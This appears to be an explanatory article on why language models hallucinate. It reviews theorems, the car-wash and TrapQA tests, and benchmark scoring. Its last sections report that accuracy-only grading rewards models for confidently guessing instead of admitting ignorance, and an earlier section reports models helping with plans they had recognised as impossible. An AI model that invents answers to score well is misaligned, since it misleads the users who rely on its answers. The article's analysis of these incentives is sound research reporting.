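The biggest difference is in who asks. The singleton rate predicts errors on questions that resemble the training text, but everyone who writes to a shop's support bot asks about that shop. If the shop's policy was never in the training text, because it is new or internal, the training text answers none of the questions about it, even if the singleton rate for policies in general is 20%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume that questions and training text come from the same distribution, and they expect more errors where the assumption fails. A support bot without retrieval is an extreme example. The kettle's owner asked such a bot about a product it had no record of, and the theorem's percentages are probably far too low for that case.

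Once retrieval puts the policy in the model's input, an answer can be compared with it, and Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument for why errors must then occur. Models still make some errors, but not because the fact was missing.

### Which systems the theorem binds

A program that answered "I don't know" to every question about birthdays would never give a false date. This is consistent with the theorem because the program would be very badly calibrated. Writers who mention a birthday nearly always give the date, so "I don't know" would have a probability close to 1 in the program and close to 0 in the training text. That makes δ close to 1, which pushes the theorem's lower bound on the error rate below zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees any errors.

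A base model can't avoid inventing answers by admitting ignorance, at least while it fits the text. It learns to write "I don't know", but in the theorem's setting a calibrated model does so about as often as the writers of its training text did when the same person came up. That frequency reflects what those writers didn't know and is unrelated to gaps in the model's own information.

Bad calibration alone does not reduce errors. A model that confidently picked a single date for each stranger would also have a large δ, and it would be wrong as often as one that spread its guesses evenly. Post-training can reduce errors by moving probability from the dates to the abstention. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models. Vempala goes further in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk with the same title as the paper, and sees no reason in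 principle why post-training couldn't bring the rate down to zero.

In the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of the text. The proof does not depend on writing one word at a time. By the chain rule, any assignment of probabilities to whole texts can be rewritten as probabilities for the next token, and vice versa, so the proof also covers a model that produces a paragraph all at once. The theorem therefore counts against the popular explanation that chatbots make things up because they are "just autocomplete", and go wrong when they have written "Adam Kalai was born on" and have to finish the sentence. Kalai and colleagues remark that people also speak one word at a time.

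Next-token prediction may still be partly at fault, because the equivalence ignores how much computation a model would need. A real model may well start a sentence that it has no good way to finish. The theorem refutes the popular "autocomplete" explanation only if that explanation attributes invented answers to the word-by-word method. If "autocomplete" means a program that imitates its training text, the theorem supports the explanation more than it refutes it.

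### Experiments with the singleton rate

Commercial developers rarely publish their training text, so outsiders can't easily count its singletons. Miao and Kearns (2025) instead made their own training data and varied how often each fact appeared. Their paper, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, uses "monofact" to mean singleton. It tests a 2023 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, who reviewed the study.

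The simplest experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training example was a film record listing an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. The models trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 of their own, and any combination that was not a real record counted as an error. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the error rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

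The error rate rises with the singleton rate, as predicted, but the slope is about half what the rule of thumb would suggest. On that line, a singleton rate of 20% goes with an error rate of roughly 10%. This is compatible with the theorem, which subtracts the calibration gap, because the models became less well calibrated as the singleton rate went up. But the rule of thumb can be far off for a poorly calibrated model. Miao and Kearns tried to turn the bound into an exact formula, but the numbers varied too much between models and data sets.

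They then trained four small language models on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer errors. In another experiment, they deliberately spoiled the calibration of one model, T5-Small, by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in its training. The model became overconfident about the repeated examples, and its error rate fell by roughly 40%, with no loss of accuracy when the researchers prompted it for particular facts. This is the result one would expect if calibration forces a model to spread probability over unseen statements.

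Repeating facts in the training text may be less useful than it sounds. In the study's two GPT-2 models, which have the same general design as most current chatbots, late repetition worsened the results and early repetition cut errors by only 8 to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. All of the models tested are tiny by current standards, and no comparable test on a frontier model's training text seems to exist.

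### Whether invention is unavoidable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much broader claim that no computable model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They define the truth as a function that gives the one correct output for every input. They count a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from the function's for at least one input.

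Their proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all the possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question, and a small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

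The proof is sound, but a customer can learn very little from it. It defines the truth so that it contradicts the models' answers, and the same method would work against any other computer program that had to answer every question. It gives no error rate. Xu and colleagues extend the conclusion to real chatbots by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. This shows that each model fails at some problem, but not that anyone will ask about that problem.

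Xu and colleagues name some problems that are hard in practice, such as listing every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet, where each extra letter doubles the number of strings. The kettle question is not hard in this way, since a table with one row would answer it. They acknowledge that their result does not account for errors on problems a model can compute. They also exempt systems that get information about the truth from outside their training examples, including those that use retrieval.

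A later paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), proves a stronger version, in which every model fails on infinitely many questions under the same standard of acceptable answers. It also argues that these failures can still be a negligible share of what people ask. For example, a chatbot that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, though users would almost never ask one.

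Kalai and colleagues reply to the inevitability claim with a counterexample, a system that answers from a database of questions and answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood. Xu and colleagues concede that a model which never answers never hallucinates, but they maintain that once it answers any question outside its training data, it will be wrong in *some* formal world. That is true, and it is where the two sides differ. The calculator is right about 3 + 8 in the actual world because its designers built in the rule for addition, and a formal world in which the sum is 12 does not make that answer wrong. The counterexample is the better guide to whether a useful system could avoid inventing answers, though a system that narrow would disappoint most chatbot users.

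Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough on its own to prevent hallucination. They say a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Working in Kalai and Vempala's framework, they prove that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not. The proof relies mainly on two assumptions, that facts are rare among all possible statements and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. Suppose there are at most a million facts and a trillion unseen statements. Then each unseen statement has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true, so any new statement the model produces is almost sure to be false. More training data can't fix this as long as the model keeps innovating.

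The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can get a new sum right. The framework also defines truth only by the source of the training text. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that appears nowhere in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. This definition makes the link between innovation and hallucination less surprising than it first appears.

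Das and Srivastava tried to loosen the definition in an experiment. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, generated new text, and had people and four language models judge whether each result could be a review. The share of failures closely followed the share of new text. But the judges were checking whether the text was plausible, not whether it was true, so a fluent review of a restaurant that never existed would have passed.

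## When familiar wording overrides the logic of a question

The kettle bot could not have reasoned its way to the right answer because it lacked a fact it needed, but models also get questions wrong when they have every fact they need. In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted one such question. He wanted to get his car washed and asked whether he should walk or drive to the nearest car wash, 50 meters away. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk, but he should drive because the car has to be at the car wash.

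Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, then put the question to 53 models. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 of them said "walk" on the first try. Over ten further tries each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. The usual wrong reply was that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. This sounds plausible, and both statements are true, but they don't imply that someone who wants a clean car should leave it at home.

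Perplexity's Sonar at first correctly recommended driving, but for a bad reason. It argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten further tries, it made the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

Opper also had a polling company ask 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them said "drive". Some of the rest may have tapped a button without thinking, but the question clearly misleads people too.

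### How a short distance wins

A shortcut is a surface cue that usually accompanies the right answer in training and that a model follows even when it misleads. A short distance is one such cue, because most people who wonder whether to walk or drive 50 meters should walk, and the text they write reflects that. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers for language models, reports an average accuracy of 40% on questions where a hidden physical constraint makes the usual answer wrong, and attributes the errors to the learned link between "nearby" and "walk". That is a reasonable guess, but a wrong answer alone doesn't show which words in the question produced it.

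Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested the link more directly by varying the distance. They used seven open-weight models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect, and computed a score for each version of the question:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favors walking; a score of 2.2, for example, makes "walk" about nine times as probable as "drive". Li and colleagues tested 14 distances to the car wash, from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, then did the same with a coffee shop. Distance should decide how to get to the coffee shop, but it is irrelevant to the car wash. A model that treated the need for the car as a rule would therefore favor driving to the car wash at every distance, and its score would stay the same.

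None of the seven did this. In every model the car-wash score fell as the distance grew, in much the same way as the coffee-shop score, but from a lower starting point:

s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

The average shift δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. The purpose of the trip therefore affected the odds, but only as one factor weighed against the distance. For six of the models, the distance outweighed the purpose at close range, and they switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

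The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving. Its preference for walking was already weak, at 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 meters away. A shift of −2.5 brings that down to about −1.6, or odds of five to one in favor of driving. Someone who asked it only the original question would have concluded that it had recognized that the car was needed, but its score depended on distance much as the others' did.

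### Whether the models had the fact

A model trained on trillions of tokens presumably has the information that a car wash washes cars. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a question about a car wash 100 meters away. With no extra instructions, the model was wrong in all 20 trials. When Jo told it to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, it was right in 17 of 20. In all 17, its statement of the task was mainly about the car, as in "Get your car to the car wash", while in the three failures it was about the person.

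Those instructions contained no facts about cars, so the model must already have had the fact it needed. Once it had written that the car must get to the car wash, every later token depended on that sentence as well as on the distance. Supplying facts worked less well. When Jo told the model which car the user owned and that it was parked in the driveway, the model answered correctly in only 6 of 20 trials.

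This was a small pilot with one model and one question, and the remedy proved unreliable in a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same instructions worked in all 100 trials on their own. Inside a long prompt from a real product, they worked in none of 20 trials under one setup and 6 of 20 under another. Companies that run support bots often write long prompts, so a fix that works when tested alone may fail in the product.

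In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) made the larger claim that failures like this come from suppressed rather than missing knowledge. They wrote 1,145 questions that ask for help with an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and added numbers that prompt calculation. Of the 12 models tested, the best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time and the worst 8.8%. Models failed more often when a question contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had already got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

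To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues took answers from four models and asked again without the original framing. More than 90% of the new answers were right. But the researchers retested only answers in which the model had noticed the problem and then helped with the plan anyway. Those made up 13.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers. In another 41.1%, it never mentioned the problem. The result shows that models often go along with a plan they have recognized as impossible, but it doesn't establish what they knew in the more common case, when they never mentioned the problem.

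### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also get the car-wash question right by following a different shortcut. If it had learned to answer "drive" whenever someone mentions a car, it would pass the test but give bad advice to someone going to the car wash just to buy a gift card.

Li and colleagues therefore built 100 pairs of questions that differ by at most a few words. In one pair, the item is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, in one version and a lamp in the other. The change reverses the right answer. Five human raters judged every version before any model received it. The table shows how often the raters and some of the ten models chose the option that the constraint requires.

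| | When the constraint applies (higher is better) | When it doesn't (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the constrained option in both versions. Ordinary tests would have missed this because they include only questions where the constraint applies. The raters' figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which most raters agreed.

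The scores are much higher than the car-wash results suggest. Most of these models handle most hidden constraints well, and the errors are concentrated in questions where an object has to be at the destination. On those, the ten models were correct 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of constraint. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, their answer was "drive" only 46% of the time.

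Prompts that tell the model to think first barely improved answers to these pairs. Li and colleagues tested three such prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations produced a reliable improvement, which was small. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made its answers slightly worse, because it listed conditions where none applied. This suggests that Jo's instructions make a model more likely to recommend driving, as well as helping it reason. It is still consistent with Jo's result, since a model that always gets a question wrong can only improve.

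### Two scientists and one decisive fact

In the car wash example, researchers can only assume that the model has the relevant fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, checked separately whether the model had the facts it needed. Their test, TrapQA, includes 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. One question describes a prominent theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten.

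The person is either Einstein or Witten and never won the prize. Einstein did win it, so the person must be Witten. In separate conversations, Hu and colleagues asked the model whether each man had won the prize. A model that answers both questions correctly but still chooses Einstein seems to have had the facts and failed to use them.

They tested four models, each in two settings, without web search. The last column counts only questions where the model had answered both factual checks correctly.

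| Model | Setting | Errors on all questions | Errors when both checks were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low thinking | 2.50% | 2.01% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High thinking | 3.15% | 2.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High thinking | 6.22% | 2.62% |
| GPT-5.2 | High thinking | 10.26% | 6.25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | Reasoning | 10.56% | 6.04% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low thinking | 11.76% | 7.91% |
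| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low thinking | 23.90% | 18.99% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | No reasoning | 37.23% | 34.46% |

Having the facts helped the models, but they still made errors. Depending on the setting, between 36% and 80% of a model's wrong choices came on questions where it had passed both checks. More reasoning made a large difference to Claude and DeepSeek, little to GPT-5.2 and none to Gemini. Gemini's low error rate should be treated with some caution because the study had used Gemini to write the questions in an earlier step.

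The checks are imperfect because each is a yes-or-no question, so a model that can answer the one about Einstein but guesses on the one about Witten will pass both half the time. This could matter for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, which passed exactly one check on 1,133 questions, which suggests it was often guessing. It matters much less for Gemini, which passed only one on fewer than 90 questions in either setting. About four in five of Gemini's few errors came after it had passed both checks.

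When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles into the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the error rate in the worst setting was 3.38%. The models could therefore compare two sets of facts when the prompt supplied them. They had more trouble when they had to recall the deciding fact while reading a description that fitted both people.

TrapQA also has 500 everyday questions like the car wash one, each with two options. In one, someone is documenting a road toll and must decide whether to give the payroll office the original receipt or a copy. Payroll scans receipts, while the toll agency requires the original before it will give a refund. The copy should therefore go to payroll, but the word "original" can lead a model to choose the original instead. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6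 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat.

Hu and colleagues designed these questions around tempting word associations, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they show that the problem extends well beyond car washes. At least one of the four models failed on 211 of the 500 questions.

### The two-path formula

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a formula. They picture two paths from a question to an answer, each made up of a key k, the cue that the model picks up, and a task t, what the model does with it. In the car-wash question, the shortcut path goes from "50 meters" through a comparison of distances to "walk". The correct path goes from "car wash" through a check of what the job requires to "drive". Writing z for the question, yₛ for the shortcut answer and y* for the correct one, they derive

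P(yₛ | z) ÷ P(y* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) ÷ π(k*, t*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) ÷ P(y* | z; k*, t*)] ≳ 1

Here π is the frequency of a key and task in the pretraining text, and ≳ means "at least roughly". The first bracket measures how much more common the shortcut is. The second compares how firmly each path leads to its answer. If the shortcut is nine times as common and both paths are equally firm, the odds are nine to one and the model outputs "walk" about 90% of the time.

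The trouble is that the paper's definition of a shortcut and its assumptions almost guarantee that the shortcut wins. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two paths after reading a question equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a factor that measures how much better the question fits one path than the other. The words "wash my car" should affect this factor. Assumption 3.1 sets it to one for the two keys, so the question doesn't shift the odds between them, and the next assumption does the same for the tasks. The shortcut is already the more common path by definition, and a further assumption makes it at least as firm as the other.

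Suppose instead that the question fits the correct path 20 times better. The odds of nine to one become nine to twenty, and the model outputs "drive" about 69% of the time. The result therefore depends on how large we assume this factor to be.

The measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that this factor is often large. A shift of −2.0 in the log-odds divides the odds of walking by about 7, and a shift of −10.1 divides them by more than 20,000. The comparison is loose, because the coffee shop and car wash questions differ in more than the constraint, but these shifts would be hard to explain if the prompt had no effect on the odds. Some models still answered "walk" because their bias toward walking short distances was stronger than the shift.

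Hu and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They say the assumption describes cases where the two cues rarely occurred together in pretraining, and they sketch a version in which the question can shift the odds by a limited amount. That version is more realistic, but its prediction depends on quantities they could not measure in commercial models.

One of their results also complicates the emphasis on frequency. In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two scientists. If common associations win, they should have made more. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, the error rate was 8.20% in those cases and 13.52% in the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a person and a particular award, job or university. This may be right, but they didn't count such links in any training text. The formula shows how a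 common pattern could beat the correct one, and TrapQA shows that models sometimes fail to use facts they have, but the study doesn't establish that the first causes the second.

### Sentence templates as shortcuts

Researchers can get around the secrecy of training data by adding some of their own. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* to test whether a model can come to rely on the grammatical pattern of a sentence. They call this pattern a syntactic template, meaning a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb.

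Researchers took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organizations and creative works, and gave each type of fact its own template. For a country, the sentence might be "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France." The template for a book's genre was equally vague. They then trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples and tested whether the models could supply the last word.

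The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.92 out of 1 on the original templates. Its score fell to 0.51 when Shaib and colleagues moved facts into a template from another subject, for example by putting Paris in the sentence pattern for genres. The scores of the smallest and largest models, with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, fell even more. If the model had simply memorized that Paris goes with France, changing the pattern should have made little difference.

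Shaib and colleagues also changed the words while keeping the pattern. The score was 0.91 with synonyms, as one would hope, but it was still 0.90 with antonyms, which reversed or destroyed the meaning. The paper gives the example "Where is Paris undefined?", which has no sensible answer, though a model may answer "France".

In the study's best-known example, a model asked the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still replied "France". This response is untypical, although people quote it as if models ignored words altogether. When Shaib and colleagues filled the templates with random words of the right grammatical type, the 7-billion-parameter model usually failed to produce the expected answer, scoring only 0.22 in the original subject and 0.27 in another. The antonym result is stronger evidence that grammar can outweigh meaning, because those sentences still read like normal English.

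The drop from 0.92 to 0.51 also needs careful interpretation. Shaib and colleagues made every template neutral, so that no word in it would hint at geography or literature. As a result, "Paris has an association with" could end with "France", "the Seine" or "fashion". During training, the template was the only part of the sentence that indicated which kind of answer was wanted. It was useful information, and a person who had studied the same examples might well have relied on it too. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat grammar as a sign of the subject, but it can't measure how often this happens with ordinary text, where templates and subjects overlap.

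In tests on finished models, some depended far more on familiar templates than others. When judging the mood of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with synonyms in the usual templates and 0.48 when the templates came from other tasks. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 both times. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, OLMo-2-7B fell from 0.61 to 0.46, while Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

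### Syllogisms and mathematics

If familiar content always overrode logic, models would do badly on arguments with false conclusions. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk." This one is valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false. "All things with an engine need oil. Cars need oil. Therefore cars have engines" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. People tend to reject the first kind and accept the second, a tendency that psychologists have known about for decades and call belief bias.

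In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, some of which used made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons". The models averaged 81.7% accuracy. Six scored above 95%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest at 99.6%. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct scored lowest at 51.9%, about the same as random guessing.

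On average, models judged syllogisms 10.8 percentage points more accurately when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. In the four best models, the difference was less than two points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 0.9 points, and the model gave the same verdict on 99.2% of syllogisms when made-up words replaced the real ones.

The average probably exaggerates how much belief matters in the weaker models. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions about blargs as unbelievable, so three quarters of the syllogisms fell into that group. Their totals imply that a program that always answered "incorrect" would score 78% where logic and belief agree and 26% where they conflict, which would look like a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which had the largest bias in the study at 46.9 points, rejected nearly everything and accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. Its score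 may reflect a tendency to answer "incorrect" more than any effect of believability. The best models' results don't have this problem, because those models were right almost every time.

Older studies found much stronger effects of content and wording, and people still cite them as if they described current systems. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) found that the large models of the time reasoned better when the logically correct answer agreed with everyday belief. This effect has nearly disappeared in the best models for simple syllogisms. In *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure was identical. Later reasoning models did considerably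 better on such tasks, but the same group found that OpenAI's o1 was still somewhat more accurate on likely text.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. In 2026, Li and colleagues added similar remarks, such as one about the color of the couch's cover, to questions about choosing between two everyday options, and the models' performance hardly changed. This task differs from arithmetic, but an irrelevant remark alone no longer seems enough to confuse a strong model.

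The biggest change has been in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and reached silver-medal standard. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in ordinary English and solved five of the six, reaching gold-medal standard. A proof at this level is a long chain of steps, and one invalid step can ruin it. It is very hard to see how a program could write five such proofs by matching familiar phrases.

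However, a model that does well at mathematics can still get the car-wash question wrong. A mathematics problem states its conditions, and its wording makes clear that it needs careful reasoning. Poddar and colleagues likewise told their models to judge whether each conclusion followed. The car-wash question leaves the decisive condition unstated and sounds like small talk about a short trip. A model that can reason very well may not do so when nothing in the question prompts it.

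### When an answer is "linguistic rather than logical"

People sometimes describe chatbot answers as "linguistic rather than logical". This is fair when an answer follows the familiar wording of a question even though the logic leads elsewhere. Wording and logic usually lead to the same answer, so it is hard to tell from a single answer which one the model followed without changing one and keeping the other. If swapping "couch" for "lamp" should reverse the answer and doesn't, the model was not applying the constraint. The description is wrong if the answer stays the same, as it should, when real words are replaced with made-up ones like "blargs". Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers nearly always stayed the same in this test.

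By this test, some correct answers are linguistic too. GPT-OSS-120B said "drive", but its preference still varied with the distance, which was irrelevant. The wording influenced the models that said "walk" more than the logic did, but "rather than" is too strong for them, because the purpose of the trip still moved their odds towards driving.

It is out of date to say that language models in general let familiar wording override the logic of a question. Small models do this on syllogisms, and many larger ones do it on questions where someone has to bring an object along, but the best models don't do it on problems that clearly call for reasoning.

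This explanation also doesn't fit the original kettle answer, because a model without the manual had nothing to reason from. But if the company adds the manual to the prompt, and the bot still replies "Hold the power button for five seconds" when the manual says the light goes out by itself, the familiar instruction has overridden the manual. The company can test for this by editing a copy of the manual to say that the button should be held for ten seconds. If the bot is using the manual, its answer will change to ten.

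## Why chatbots answer instead of saying they do not know

A kettle bot without the manual could still honestly reply, "I don't have that information." Post-training can make this reply more likely, but chatbots still guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an "I don't know" or a question about where the letters came from.

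That paper, published in *Nature*, develops an argument that Kalai and colleagues first made in 2025 alongside their theorem about pretraining. The theorem explains where many false statements come from. The argument is that these statements persist through later training because developers mostly judge their models by tests that reward guessing.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A benchmark is a standard set of questions that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer, its expected score is

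0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

and if it abstains, its score is 0. Over a thousand questions like this, a model that always guesses collects about 300 points and a model that always abstains collects none. The guessing model also makes about 700 false statements, but they cost it nothing.

Guessing scores better than abstaining even when the guess is unlikely to be right. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being a stranger's birthday, so a thousand such guesses earn about 2.7 points on average, while a thousand abstentions earn zero. Kalai and colleagues prove the general case. At least one possible answer must earn the point, so at least one guess has some chance of scoring, while an abstention has none. The proof applies to any kind of model, so a chatbot with a search tool faces the same choice whenever the search finds nothing useful.

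The proof assumes that the grader never gives credit for abstaining, but some tests do give credit for it. In BBQ, a test of social bias, a chatbot reads about a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and earns the point by answering "I don't know" when asked who probably planted the bomb.

### Charging for wrong answers

An obvious remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs one point, the 30% guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model does better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose that the test's designers pick a confidence threshold, t, and make a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

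p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p − t, so the expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the three suggested thresholds, with ordinary grading in the top row. "I don't know" scores zero in every row.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
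| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The September 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but the formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise a model's expected score whenever its confidence was above 67%, so a model that was 70% sure would gain by ignoring the instruction to abstain below 75%.

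Penalties like these are not new. Several Indian entrance exams use them, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues add the requirement that every question state the penalty, so that the model has it in its input. If a test hides the penalty, its size determines whether a model that often abstains will outscore one that usually guesses. If the question states it, one model can do well in both cases by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. The *Nature* paper calls this an open rubric. It also describes an equivalent version in which errors score zero and abstaining earns t points. At a threshold of 0.75, a model gets 0.75 for "I don't know" and can expect only 0.3 from the guess that is 30% likely to be right.

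### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that were influential or appeared on influential leaderboards, and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, where a program checks whether a software fix passes its tests; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields.

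The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' messages on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign a score of 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer. This conclusion comes from reading the instructions, not from testing how the grader scores such replies.

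Humanity's Last Exam also checks whether models' stated confidence is well calibrated. This is useful, but it doesn't measure how often models invent answers. A model that gave a false answer to every question and stated 0% confidence each time would get a perfect calibration score.

Benchmarks affect models indirectly, through developers who use scores to choose training data, methods and which model to release. In a post about the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The same arithmetic also applies in post-training if the reward is one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. This account is plausible, but the survey shows only that the incentive exists, not how much of any chatbot's guessing it explains.

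### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

The post's comparison of two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, shows what an accuracy score leaves out.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard that ranked by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini was wrong almost three times as often. In every hundred questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than GPT-5-thinking-mini and ended up with two more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones. When GPT-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

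Deducting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking and put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a full point deducted, it would score −4 per hundred questions and the other model −51, though GPT-5-thinking-mini would still have done slightly better by abstaining every time.

Kalai and colleagues later reported that the GPT-5 model also became the more accurate of the two when the questions included the scoring rule. Its lower accuracy on the ordinary test seems to have come from caution rather than from knowing less.

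### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a simple precaution, which was to answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed.

On the ordinary test, the precaution reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When each question included the scoring rule, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the researchers changed the method so that the model never abstained and instead picked the better of its two answers.

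The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero on their ordinary answers, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model got fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer right, even though the question included the score for abstaining.

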